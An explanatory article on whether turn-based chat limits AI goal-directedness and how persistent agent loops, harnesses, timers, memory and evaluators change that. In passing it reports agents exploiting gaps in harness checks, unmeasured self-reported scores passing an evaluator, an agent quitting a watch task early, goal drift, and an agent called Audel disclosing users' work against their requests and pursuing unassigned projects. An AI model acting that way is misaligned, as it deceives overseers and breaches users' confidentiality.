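# Does turn-based prompting limit goal-directedness, and what changes with persistent agent loops?

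## What are a chat turn and a goal-directed system?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The chatbot replies when someone sends it a message and does nothing between messages. Developers can also run the same kind of model as an agent, which may work for hours or days, edit files, send email and start again the next morning without anyone sending it a new message.

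Perhaps the contrast exists because a chat model cannot pursue anything beyond its next reply, and an agent is a different sort of system. Or perhaps the software around the model makes it passive, and adding a timer and a file of notes is enough to change that. Deciding between these explanations requires a rough idea of what happens inside a chat turn and a more precise word than "agency".

### Inside a chat turn

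A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude, a token covers about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes how likely each possible next token is. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the process. The model computes these probabilities using numbers called weights, which developers set during training. They first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then train it further to act as an assistant. After training, conversations normally don't change the weights.

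A model call is a single use of the model, in which it receives text and returns text. The text it receives is its context, and the context window is the maximum size of a call in tokens. OpenAI counts the input, the reply and any reasoning the model writes before the reply toward that maximum. Current flagship Claude models have context windows of up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* by the estimate in Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. All the information a reply draws on comes from the model's weights or its context.

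A chat turn is one message from a user together with the model's complete reply. The model ends its reply by producing a special end-of-turn token. Meta's *Llama 3.1*, a guide for programmers, describes this token as a signal to the "executor", the software that runs the model. The executor then stops requesting tokens, and the user gets the reply. The model does no more computation on the conversation until another request arrives.

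A chat model seems to remember earlier messages because the software resends the transcript with each request. OpenAI calls each text generation request "independent and stateless", and Anthropic describes its own service the same way. In an example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the greeting "Hello, Claude" comes to 12 tokens of input. The next request adds only a short question but comes to 30 tokens, because it also includes the greeting and the model's answer. Both companies can now store the conversation on their own servers, so the programmer doesn't have to resend it. OpenAI still bills every earlier token as input, because the model still has to process the earlier text.

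The transcript can differ from what the model wrote in two ways that matter for goals. First, a programmer can insert replies that the model never wrote. Anthropic allows these "synthetic" assistant messages, and the model has no separate record to check them against. Second, the transcript may omit things the model did write. In *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, Google tells programmers to delete the model's private reasoning from the previous turn before they send the history back, so a plan that appears only in the reasoning disappears at the end of the turn unless someone summarises it and puts it back.

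A model's weights usually stay fixed while it is in use, though researchers are working on alternatives. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), counts 87 papers on methods that update weights during use, including a periodic "sleep" phase that moves material from the context into the weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026), a comment on a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, describes a model that adjusts its own weights. The researchers tested it by giving it a damaged version of itself to repair. If such methods spread, a conversation could change a model permanently. In the chat products and agents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe in their manuals, only text carries over from one call to the next.

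### Tools, harnesses and agents

A language model on its own cannot look at a calendar or send a message. Programmers give it tools, which are functions the model can request by writing in an agreed format. According to Meta, the model produces the request, and other software executes it and returns the result as new text. The Llama format has two stopping tokens. One marks the end of a turn, and the other marks a pause after a tool request, when the executor must call the model again with the result.

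A single turn can therefore contain many model calls. For example, when a user asks for the temperature in London, the model requests a weather lookup and stops. The application runs the lookup and appends the result, and another model call produces the reply the user reads. A turn can include more than one such lookup.

The software that manages all this is called the harness. It builds the context for each call, carries out tool requests and decides when to call the model again. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* similarly distinguishes a standard language model, which only generates text, from the harness, which turns that text into action. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* adds that the harness also keeps state. In an agent loop, the harness repeatedly calls the model and feeds the results of its actions back to it. *Designing agentic loops*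 (Willison, 2025) accordingly defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

Willison's definition doesn't specify how long the loop lasts or who starts it. A run is one stretch of activity, from the event that wakes the agent to the point where it stops. A persistent agent is one that its harness wakes repeatedly over an open-ended period, with stored state that carries over between runs. It doesn't have to run all the time. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide to building them on the company's servers, describes them as "durable identities, not always-on processes". On those servers, saved data and schedules survive a shutdown, but anything held only in working memory is lost. A long run eventually fills the context window. Harnesses handle this through compaction, which replaces the long context with a summary so that the agent can continue.

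### Four properties behind the word "agency"

Suppose that on Monday morning a user pastes the week's appointments into a chat and asks the assistant to keep the diary free of clashes. The model finds that the dentist overlaps with a budget meeting, proposes Thursday for the dentist, and the turn ends. On Tuesday a colleague books a call over the user's lunch, and the assistant does nothing because its turn has ended. The user's instruction was ongoing, but the assistant acted on it only during Monday's turn.

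Whether the assistant is an agent with a goal depends on which feature of agency one has in mind. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) argue against ranking agents on a single scale. They list seven capacities that a system can have in different degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. Their scheme is useful, but some of its entries combine things that are separate in the diary case. They define goal-directedness as both having or acquiring goals and putting resources towards them, and decision-making as both selecting and initiating a behaviour. Four narrower properties are more useful for the question of turn-based prompting.

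Initiation is whatever starts a stretch of activity. On Monday it was the user's message. A harness could also call the model every hour, whenever a new booking appears in the calendar, or at a time the agent requested in an earlier run. Even a simple device can start without a user. Chai and Railton's example of minimal agency is a motion-sensitive light switch, which responds to a stimulus without being asked. A program that moved one appointment at random every hour would also start without a user, but it would have no aim.

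Goal origin is where the goal came from. The user supplied it here, but a goal can also come from the designer's standing instructions, from training, or from text that the agent wrote earlier. Chai and Railton observe that humans still specify most goals of AI systems, but that agency does not require this, since animals and people form and revise their own ends. If the user asks only for a summary of the week, the assistant might decide unprompted that Friday afternoons should be free, move one of the five appointments in the way although it could move them all, and end its turn. The goal would be the system's own, but the system would have made little effort towards it, and the goal would be lost because the next conversation starts without that text.

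Goal-directedness is how far a system uses the abilities it has towards a goal. The definition comes from Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, who wanted to separate effort from skill. They compare an agent's average score on a task with two reference points: the score from actions chosen at random, and the score the agent would reach with full use of its relevant abilities. In words, the measure is

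goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (full-use score − random score)

In a week with twelve clashes, random changes would clear two on average. Separate tests of the assistant's skills (reading times, finding free slots) indicate that it could clear ten. If it clears six, its goal-directedness is (6 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2), or 0.5. A weaker model that could clear at most six, and does, scores 1. A model can thus do a task imperfectly and still be fully goal-directed, though most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested were not fully goal-directed. The task reaches the agent as part of its input, so a high score doesn't show whether the model has goals of its own. The Monday chat could score 1 even though the user started it and supplied the goal, and nothing of the chat remained by Tuesday.

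Goal persistence is whether the same goal still guides a system's actions later. Say the user saves the instruction in a note that the harness inserts at the start of every conversation. Six months later, the assistant still looks for clashes each time the user writes, but it checks only the first appointment of each day. The goal has persisted even though the user still starts every turn and owns the goal, and the assistant uses only a fraction of its abilities. A goal must still guide some action to count as persisting. A system can also gradually depart from its assigned goal, which is called goal drift. This would happen if, after weeks of requests to squeeze in one more meeting, the assistant began to favour a full diary over one without clashes.

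Because the model's weights are fixed, a tendency trained into them is present in every call without any memory, but a goal introduced in a conversation lasts only as long as some text carries it into the next context.

### Behaviour or an inner state?

One family of definitions looks only at behaviour and counts a system as having a goal if its actions tend to bring the goal about across varying circumstances. Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a precise measure, which *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) explains with a mouse in a maze. The mouse has the goal of reaching the cheese to the extent that the hypothesis "it is choosing the best moves for reaching the cheese" predicts its moves well. The measure is lowest when the mouse wanders at random and highest when it makes the uniquely best move every time. This approach draws on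 the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which attributing a goal to a system is justified when doing so helps to explain and predict what it does.

The other family of definitions requires an inner state. In the belief-desire tradition that Rajcic and Søgaard trace to the philosopher Donald Davidson, an agent acts on a goal only if an inner state, such as a desire for the cheese, causes the action. A diary assistant that cleared every clash would meet the behavioural definition, but to meet this one it would also need a state that functions as a desire for a diary without clashes.

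Behavioural definitions are hard to apply when a system would behave the same way with or without the goal. With no cheese in the maze, a mouse seeking cheese looks the same as one wandering about, and a week with no clashes doesn't show whether the assistant has the goal of clearing them. The same behaviour can also fit several goals. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse is after this cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. Similarly, an assistant that clears clashes by cancelling meetings might be aiming at an orderly diary or an empty one, and a week without clashes would not show which. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise the safety concern that a system with unwanted inner goals could behave well for as long as good behaviour served those goals.

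Inner-state definitions are hard to apply because many different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behavior, so there may be no common signature to look for. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it, and that no objective measure exists. They add that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that searches for something yellow can be after cheese without representing cheese.

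Their experiment tested the raw weights of very simple networks, however, and looking at a language model's internal activity during a task has given better results. Arghal and colleagues had an open model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, move through small grid mazes towards a goal square. From its internal activity they recovered a coarse map of its own position and the goal's location, along with plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with both the map and the plans. Such a map is much less than a desire, but it helps distinguish a system that is wrong about where the goal is from one that is heading somewhere else, which is often impossible from the moves alone. For example, when the researchers placed a useless key in some mazes, the model picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its moves off the best route went towards the key. We can't tell from those moves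 whether the key had become a goal or was merely a distraction.

The choice of definition also determines where to look for a persistent agent's goal. On the behavioural view, we look at the whole system of model, harness and stored notes, and an instruction in a text file can maintain a goal as well as anything in the weights. Someone who thinks a goal requires a desire has to ask whether a file that the harness reloads each morning could be part of that desire. Both sides can still agree on how a timer changes the agent's behaviour, which is what most experiments measure.

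Whether turn-based prompting limits goal-directedness depends on three questions, which can have different answers. The first is what starts activity, and whether the need for a prompt lies in the model or in the harness. The second is whether a model's goals extend only to the end of the reply, to some later point in the conversation, or past the conversation. The third is whether the original goal still guides what the model does after a harness has kept calling it for days.

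## Is waiting for a prompt a property of the model?

Between calls, a chat model runs no computation that could count as waiting for the next message, and the next call doesn't show how long the gap was unless the software writes the time into the context. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes a user who goes to a café and returns to the conversation two hours later. Without a timestamp, the model receives the same input as it would have after two seconds.

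### The same call in a chat and in a loop

We can write a model call as

y(t) = M(c(t))

Here c(t) is the context of call number t, M is the model with its fixed weights, and y(t) is the text it returns. Software often picks tokens partly at random, so the same context can lead to different replies, but the odds of each reply depend only on the context. Because t counts calls rather than hours, the formula doesn't determine when call t + 1 happens.

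In a chat, the next context is the old one with the reply and a person's new message added to the end:

c(t+1) = c(t) + y(t) + u(t+1)

In an agent loop, the harness H builds the next context from more ingredients:

c(t+1) = H(c(t), y(t), r(t), f(t), k(t))

The new terms are r(t), the results of tool requests; f(t), the stored files; and k(t), the clock. H may keep the old context whole, shorten it, or discard it and restart from a file. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, uses much the same structure, in which each action depends on fixed instructions, the current observation and whatever the system retrieves from memory.

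The need for a prompt is a property of H, not M. M is the same function in a chat and in a loop, but in a chat H adds the reply to the context and waits for a person to write before calling M again. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists the rules for filling the context window and for ending a run among the things any harness has to define. Anthropic sells developers both direct access to a model, for those who write their own loops, and a ready-made harness for "long-running tasks and asynchronous work".

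The formulas show that a loop doesn't need a new kind of model, but a chat model may still do poorly in one, because the same function can behave very differently on different inputs. For example, a model trained only on conversations might respond to a timer's message by asking an absent user a question.

Turn-based prompting limits what we can infer from a chatbot's silence. Even if training had given a model a strong tendency to pursue some project of its own, it would be just as inactive between turns as a model without that tendency, because neither is running.

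### Why a model without memory needs notes

Because the weights don't change, M can use a past event only if c(t) contains a trace of it. In decision theory, a policy maps what an agent observes to an action, and a memoryless policy uses only the current observation. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a language model as a memoryless policy. One program describes the current state of a task in a prompt, the model replies, and another program extracts an action from the reply.

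A memoryless policy is good enough when the current observation shows everything that matters. In noughts and crosses, a player needs only the board, because the order of the earlier moves doesn't affect the best next move. The policy fails when two situations look the same but require different actions.

*Learning Policies with External Memory*, by Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, illustrates the failure with a cart that carries loads from a loading point on the right to an unloading point on the left. The cart can't sense whether it is loaded. Halfway along the track, an empty cart should go right and a full one should go left, but the view is the same, so a fixed rule sends both in the same direction. One bit of external memory solves this. The cart sets the bit to 1 at the unloading point and drives right while the bit is 1. At the loading point it sets the bit to 0 and drives left. The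 rule is still memoryless, because it uses only the current view and the current value of the bit. Peshkin and colleagues compare the trick to leaving a book by the door so you remember to take it to work.

An office agent can have the same problem as the cart. Suppose a harness runs it every morning with the contents of a project folder and an instruction to invoice the client once the project is finished. On Tuesday the folder shows that the work is finished, so the agent sends the invoice. If nothing in the context has changed on Wednesday, the model has no basis for acting differently, and the client gets a second invoice. Including a file with the line "invoice sent on Tuesday" in the context would let the model tell the two mornings apart.

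When the agent writes the note also matters. Peshkin and colleagues distinguish designs in which writing to memory is a separate action from those in which the agent writes and acts in the same step. With a separate action, the cart uses an extra step to write. If the invoice agent crashes after sending the email but before saving the note, Wednesday's context is as misleading as before. The agent could avoid this problem by checking its sent mail, which already has a record of the email.

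This repair applies well beyond the cart and invoice examples. *The act of remembering* (2020) states that if the external memory is "expressive enough", the best memoryless policy with access to it will do as well as the best policy of any kind for the original problem. A memoryless rule combined with a finite store amounts to what decision theorists call a finite-state controller. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) defines this as an automaton that moves between internal states according to what it observes and produces actions. In a persistent agent, the saved files are the internal state, and the model and harness together produce the next action and the next version of the files. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (2013), an online copy of a 1999 paper, notes that finite controllers can remember events arbitrarily far in the past, so an agent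 with a small store can still use the note "Invoice sent" a year later.

So the model's lack of memory places no general limit on the goals it can pursue with a store. But the result concerns the best possible policy, and an actual model may fail to store a fact needed in a later call. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes the ideal as a "sufficient statistic", a summary that keeps everything in the history that bears on choosing the next action. Most agents avoid choosing what to keep by saving the whole transcript. According to *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026), the model then has to find the relevant facts repeatedly in a growing transcript.

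### A ticket price checked twelve times

Suppose someone wants a train ticket for less than €80. The price can be checked every 6 hours for 3 days, or 12 times in total. The ticket costs €95 at every check except the ninth, at 54 hours, when it costs €78.

In a chat, the user opens a new conversation once a day, at checks 4, 8 and 12, and asks whether the ticket is below €80. The model looks up the page each time, finds €95 and correctly says no, so the user never learns about the €78 ticket.

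Suppose a timer now sends the same question every 6 hours, with an instruction to email the user if the answer is yes. At checks 4, 8 and 12 the model gets the same question and price as in the chat, so it gives the same answer. At check 9 the page shows €78 and the model emails the user. The model has the same ability and inclination to find the ticket as before. If the user had asked at hour 54, the model would have found the cheap ticket in the chat too, and a user who asked every 6 hours, including at night, would have matched the timer. If the low price is equally likely to appear at any one of the twelve checks, a user who asks once a day has a 3 in 12 chance of catching it, while the timer always catches it.

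This version of the task needs no memory, because each call can compare the price on the page with the €80 limit. For "Tell me when it drops by €15", the ninth call has to know the starting price. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of task among its 100 watching jobs on imitation websites, such as waiting for a post to reach 100 likes or to get 100 more. With one of the waiting tools tested, the older chat model GPT-4o succeeded on 50% of the tasks with a fixed target and 23% of those that depended on a starting value. GPT-5.4, a frontier model at the time of the tests, scored 64% on the first kind and 77% on the second.

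The benchmark also includes a test similar to the ticket experiment. Maldaner and colleagues gave the same models one of two tools for waiting. The first, "sleep", pauses the agent for as many seconds as the model chooses. The second, "wait_for", takes a description of the awaited event. Ordinary software then compares the page with an earlier copy once a second, and calls the model only when something has changed, to check whether it is the awaited event. On tasks that lasted up to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 69 of 100 with wait_for and 56 with sleep. The median cost per task was $0.48 with wait_for and $4.65 with sleep, because models using sleep often paused for only 5 or 10 seconds at a time, or not at all.

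Microsoft Research's earlier *Tell me when* reports the same weakness. Agents that could read email and look up prices still failed to monitor them, because they either gave up after a few attempts or filled their context window by checking constantly. The researchers wrapped the agent in software that repeats a set of actions at an adjustable interval until a condition holds. In initial tests, success on one-hour tasks rose from 5.6% to 33.3%. Two thirds of the tasks still failed, so scheduling solved only part of the problem.

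### Mistral's passive agents

The French company Mistral once sold agents that had tools but could not start work without a user. In an undated help page, *Do agents make autonomous decisions or take actions on my behalf?*, Mistral told users of its chatbot Le Chat that agents "do not run in the background, schedule tasks, or act without your input". Users could connect these agents to a calendar or a mailbox, but the agents used the connection only when the user told them to during a conversation.

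Mistral renamed Le Chat to Vibe in May 2026. Mistral's *Vibe gets to work* (2026) announced that users could set a prompt to run once or every day, week or month. According to Mistral's manual page *Schedule tasks*, the software runs the saved prompt at the set time "like any other task". A user can schedule a prompt from a chat, for example by asking for it to run every weekday morning. Scheduled tasks can also send email if the user has authorised this in advance.

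Mistral was also updating its models that spring, so the product change wasn't a controlled experiment. But the new features didn't require separate models for chatting and for acting. heise online's *Mistral AI*, a news report, says that Mistral Medium 3.5 can give a quick chat reply or work through a complex agent task, and that Mistral planned to make it the standard model in Le Chat. Mistral's *Vibe*, the manual's overview, says that every mode runs on the same Mistral models. The agents' passivity was a product decision, which the help page had presented as a way to keep the user in control.

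### What repeated calls don't provide

A timer gives the model more occasions to act, but it doesn't make any single call better. Suppose the model misreads one price in ten as below the limit, and the errors are independent. Before the price really falls at check 9, the timer has triggered eight checks, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. For the user who asked only at checks 4 and 8, the chance was 19%.

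The harness can greatly affect a model's score, but most of the skill seems to come from the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a coding test on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the problems in one harness and 34% in another, though the model wrote the code in both cases. When *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared several harnesses across several models, none led consistently, and a harness that helped one model could hold another back. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), which uses "scaffold" for harness, attributes 68% of the variation in coding agents' ability to the model, 24% to the harness and 7% to the particular pairing. These shares are rough. In an analysis of 10 models and 10 harnesses, the plausible range for the model's share ran from 54% to 93%.

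Elaborate harnesses don't reliably beat simple ones either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that the specialised coding harnesses sold by Anthropic and OpenAI did no better than METR's own defaults, at least with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of those defaults simply has the model act, see the result and repeat. Most likely, a poor harness prevents a model from using much of its skill, and a decent one lets it use most of it. A loop can also turn a failure into a success by returning an error message for the model to act on, but only if the model can understand the message.

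A loop also does not ordinarily change M, which is the same function after twelve checks as before the first. If the agent discovers that the ticket site leaves out a booking fee, it can write that in a file and account for the fee in later checks. The system as a whole has then learned about the fee, but the model would overlook it again without the file.

Both the model and the harness affect when a run stops. A harness can ignore the model's end-of-turn token and call the model again, or cut it off after a fixed number of calls. But a simple timer can't judge whether the job is finished. In SentinelBench, 20 of the tasks involve an event that never happens, and the only way to succeed is to keep watching until time runs out. GPT-5.4 failed 6 of these 20 with the sleep tool, compared with 1 when it had wait_for. It sometimes stopped watching and reported that it had checked the chats and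 found no mention of the user, which would have been a good answer to a single question but not to a request to keep looking.

Coding agents can have the opposite problem. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, found that the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful one. The failed runs kept going instead of giving up. Some of that difference must come from harder tasks taking longer, but an agent that recognised a dead end would have saved much of the effort. Developers can train a model to judge better when to continue and when to stop, and training on long tasks does this to some extent.

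### Control on both sides of the "Cartesian cut"

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the division of control between the model and the harness as the central design choice in building agents. It defines control as whatever links prediction to action through feedback, including choosing actions, managing memory, deciding when to stop and recovering from errors. In most current agents, the harness holds the permissions, the stopping rules and the format of the memory, and these reach the model only if the harness writes them into the context. The paper calls the boundary between model and harness the Cartesian cut, after Descartes' division of mind and body, but states that the term is not a metaphysical claim.

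The paper compares language-model agents with brains. Nervous systems evolved to regulate behaviour using feedback, and prediction developed because it improved that regulation. Fast circuits in the spinal cord keep an animal upright while slower ones choose between competing actions, and each has its own internal state and way of learning. Developers build language-model agents in the reverse order, training a model to predict text and then adding control. The paper doesn't conclude that AI should imitate brains, since much of the brain's organisation may be an accident of evolution.

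The reversed order works as well as it does because human writing is already a product of control. Manuals, code and correspondence record how people broke problems down and corrected their mistakes, so a model trained on them starts with knowledge that would take a lot of trial and error to discover. Separating the model from the software around it also has practical advantages. An agent can hand a calculation to a program that does it reliably, and developers can log every request, block some tools or limit spending without retraining the model.

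The drawback is that anything carried from one call to the next has to be put into text, which the paper calls the symbol bottleneck. "Invoice sent" is easy to write down. A vague indication that the client's address looked out of date might have influenced Tuesday's call, but it reaches Wednesday's only if someone designed a place for it or the model wrote it down. The brain's decision-making circuits always have access to signals of uncertainty and bodily state. But an agent's designers have to work out which variables like these matter and put them into words, and the paper says that neuroscientists only partly understand which ones matter even in brains. This qualifies the result about external memory, since a store is "expressive enough" only if the relevant facts get into it.

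Several other problems follow. Small changes to a prompt's format or to the way memory is written out can change an agent's behaviour even when the task is the same. A poorly designed harness may therefore hide a large capability until someone makes a minor fix, which makes the effects of an update hard to predict. The text that passes between the model and the harness can also mislead readers, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect the computation behind its actions. A model that has mostly learned from records of people's actions may also predict the results of its own actions poorly, and its errors can build up over a long run. Further training on the agent's own actions helps with this, but according to the paper, part of the problem will probably remain as long as the harness keeps important information outside the model.

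The paper describes three designs as regions of a continuous range. In a bounded service, people keep control of action. For example, the system might forecast ticket prices and recommend a day to buy, but the user would make the purchase. Such a service can still do harm if it gives bad advice or people stop checking what it tells them. A Cartesian agent is the arrangement in the ticket example, where a model reads the page and a harness decides when to call it. It is quick to build and easy to inspect, but it has the drawbacks of the bottleneck. An integrated agent would learn more of the control itself, including when to look again, what to remember and when to give up. The paper predicts that such agents would cope better with changing conditions but be harder to audit, since fewer of the important decisions would pass through software that people can read. They are also harder to build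 at present, partly because varied data from real interaction is expensive to collect.

This is a conceptual argument without experiments, and it leaves open whether keeping control outside the model limits what agents can do. The results on waiting tools are a small piece of evidence against assuming that control works better inside the model. GPT-5.4 did better, at about a tenth of the cost, with ordinary software deciding when it should look. That may change with models trained more on waiting.

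The paper also predicts that the boundary will shift. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes, to train models on tasks that involve many tool requests. Rules that programmers used to write into the harness, such as when to retry, what to save and when to stop, can then become part of M. The agent looks the same from outside because its tools and message formats don't change, but the harness controls less of its behavior. The paper warns that strong pressure to succeed can also teach a model to exploit gaps in the harness's checks.

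Control over when to start is harder to build into a model than control over when to stop. A model can learn to end its turn at the right moment, but it can't begin a call when it isn't running. Before it stops, it can at most output a request to be run again at a certain time, which the harness has to carry out.

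## How does a persistent agent loop work?

A model can schedule its own next run with only a stored time and a program that checks the clock. A persistent agent needs a few more components, which developers can add one at a time to the model behind a chatbot. Some make the system work harder at a goal it already has. Others start the system when no user is present, or keep a goal stored from one day to the next.

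### The inner loop

The innermost layer of a coding agent is the agent loop. *Practical Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) quotes an example from the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A user asks for a like button on a web page, and the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back the result. The user then tries the button and writes the next prompt.

This single turn takes several model calls, perhaps one to open a file, one to edit it and one to run the tests. If a test fails, the next context includes the error message, and the model can try a different edit. The loop ends when the model returns a reply with no tool request. A run that lasts hours or days may involve thousands of calls, according to Osmani's *Long-running Agents*.

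The inner loop mainly affects goal-directedness. A model that can debug code can't use that skill in a single reply, because it never sees the error. In a loop it sees the error and can respond to it, so the same request draws on more of its abilities. The user still starts the run and supplies the goal, which lasts only as long as the transcript.

### Sending the model back to work

The model normally determines when the inner loop ends and may stop too early, so developers put a second loop around it. *The Coming Loop*, a June 2026 essay by a developer of coding tools, describes the usual pattern. A machine takes a job from a queue, attempts it and stops, and the harness then checks whether the job is finished. If it isn't, the harness can add another message to the same session, start a new session with different context, or pass the job to another machine, so the job can continue after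 any one session ends.

Claude Code's /goal command runs this kind of loop. One of the team's examples tells the agent to raise a home page's Lighthouse score to at least 90, and to stop after five tries. Lighthouse is a tool that grades web pages out of 100. Suppose the model compresses some images, measures a score of 84 and ends its turn. A second model, the evaluator, checks the transcript against the user's condition. Because the score is still below 90, the harness sends the first model back to work. The first model removes an unused script, measures 91 and ends its turn again. The evaluator finds that the condition is met, and the run ends.

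The command can raise the goal-directedness of the whole system without changing the model. In the earlier example, if a harness kept sending the diary assistant back to work until it had cleared all ten clashes it was able to clear, the system would score 1 instead of 0.5, though the model on its own would still tend to stop at six. Progress toward the goal also depends less on the model's attention to an old message, because the evaluator checks the condition each time the model tries to stop.

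But Osmani explains that the evaluator reads only the transcript. It looks for evidence that the work meets the user's rules and doesn't judge the work's quality. It could accept a score that the model had reported without measuring. In one command, Osmani asks for the score as it appears in Lighthouse's output and tells the agent to give up after two turns without improvement. Osmani also has a separate agent check the work itself. Anthropic sells businesses a related feature called "outcomes", which grades an agent's drafts and returns only those that pass, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*.

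Developers disagree about how exact the finishing test has to be. The Claude Code team recommends criteria that a program can check, such as the number of tests passed, and Osmani advises against loops for goals like a "good" design. *The Coming Loop* argues that the harness only needs a signal useful enough to drive another attempt, which a second model's opinion can often provide. On that view, the kind of job matters more than the exactness of the test, and loops work well for translating a program into another language, finding ways to make it faster or scanning it for security holes, because the code either exists already or doesn't need to last.

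For code that does need to last, the essay reports worse results from long unattended runs than from the more closely supervised work of the previous autumn. Models tend to respond to each local failure by adding defensive code for that case. When a harness keeps sending them back to work, this code accumulates, and the software looks sturdier but becomes harder to understand. An outer loop works toward the condition the user wrote down, which may cover only part of what the user wanted.

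### The five parts of an always-on agent

Both loops eventually stop, and a user has to start them again. Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (November 2026) lists five parts that let an agent run indefinitely: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. According to Anthropic, such agents use the same core loop as other agents, and "always-on" describes only the user's experience. Most of the time, no model call is in progress and nobody is paying for tokens. During each run the agent works in a session, a transcript of messages and tool requests, and at the end it saves a record of what happened.

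Cost is one reason for this design. *Always-on assistants that are asleep most of the day* (Baeke, 2026) describes a small platform for personal agents. Keeping a computer running for each agent would mean paying around the clock for something that is idle 99% of the time. Giving the agent a fresh computer for every request would be cheap, but it would lose its installed programs and half-finished spreadsheets. The platform instead uses virtual computers that the cloud provider suspends and later restores with their files intact. Each agent runs for a few minutes a day.

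The event inbox is a lasting list of events, such as an incoming email or a timer going off. Event sources write to the list, and a separate program, the worker, takes events from it and starts runs. Anthropic warns against letting each source call the agent directly. With direct calls, two events that arrive together can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event. For example, two emails confirming that a project is finished could start two runs that each find no invoice on file and send one. If the worker handles the emails one at a time, the second run can find the first run's invoice. The inbox also tracks each event's status and can discard duplicates.

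Timers create events at set times, and a timer must be stored as data to survive a shutdown. In Claude Code, the /loop command repeats a prompt at an interval, but it runs on the user's computer and stops when the computer is off. The /schedule command runs the job in the cloud instead. Osmani notes that a recurring /loop also expires after seven days, so if it were used to check for new bug reports every hour, the checks would stop after a week, however inclined the model was to continue them.

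The inbox and the timers change what starts the agent's work, and memory makes it possible for the agent to keep a goal over time. Anthropic's engineers keep the session log outside the harness. If the harness crashes, a new copy calls a "wake" function, reads the log and resumes from the last event. If the container (the isolated workspace where the agent's code runs) fails, the model receives an error message and can retry in a new one. The agent can therefore continue as long as the log survives, even if every running process stops. The goal can still be lost or distorted in the log, especially when a summary replaces the log.

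Permissions determine which actions the agent can take without asking. No user is watching a run that starts at night, so a designer might let the agent read anything but require approval before it sends or buys something. The harness has to enforce this rule, because an instruction in the context only influences what the model requests. Security also depends on where credentials are stored. In an earlier Anthropic design, code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials, so faulty or malicious code could have reached them.

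The outbox delivers the results. In a chat, a person is waiting for the reply, but no one is waiting when a timer starts a run at three in the morning, so the agent has to send its message another way, such as by email or phone notification. Users of OpenAI's agents, called dots, can get these updates by text message, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). A user's reply is one of several events that can start a new run.

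None of these five parts gives the agent a goal. The source of the goal changes only if someone writes standing instructions that let the model decide what is worth doing.

### Reactive, scheduled and continuous agents

Laude Institute's *Headlong* (August 2026) introduces a harness built with MIT that leaves almost everything to the model. The institute contrasts it with two more common designs. A reactive agent runs when a message arrives and stops when it has dealt with it. A scheduled agent does the same, but a timer also starts it to go through a fixed checklist. A Headlong agent keeps producing thoughts whether or not anyone has written to it, and it has no checklist unless it makes one.

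If the only message in the hour starting at 12:00 arrives at 12:20, a reactive agent runs once, at 12:20. A scheduled agent with a half-hourly timer runs at 12:00, 12:20 and 12:30. The Headlong agent is active throughout the hour, so the message appears among its thoughts as an observation instead of starting a session. The agent decides whether and when to reply.

In the Laude Institute's account, the agent runs as a series of separate model calls, although the institute describes it as never asleep. The harness assembles a context from the agent's log of past thoughts and prompts the model "to choose the next thought given your past thoughts". The reply may contain reasoning, a short program or both. The harness runs any program, adds the result to the log and calls the model again. When a reply contains no program, or the program marks the work as final, the run ends and schedules its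 own next wake-up. That wake-up becomes a new log entry, which starts the next run.

A developer could therefore get much the same behaviour as Headlong's from a scheduled agent by setting the timer to start each run as soon as the previous one ended and replacing the checklist with Headlong's open-ended prompt. The short interval affects initiation, because the agent is almost always about to run. It also raises the bill, and the institute recommends setting a spending limit. The open-ended prompt affects goal origin. An interest that the agent writes down in one thought becomes part of the context for later ones, so it can turn into a project that nobody assigned, as happened with the institute's own agent, Audel.

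A single stream of thoughts also mixes the goals of different people. Everyone at the institute talks to the same Audel, and all their messages go into one log. Audel often reveals what it has been working on with someone else, even though its users have asked it not to. The institute hasn't studied what happens when two people give it conflicting instructions.

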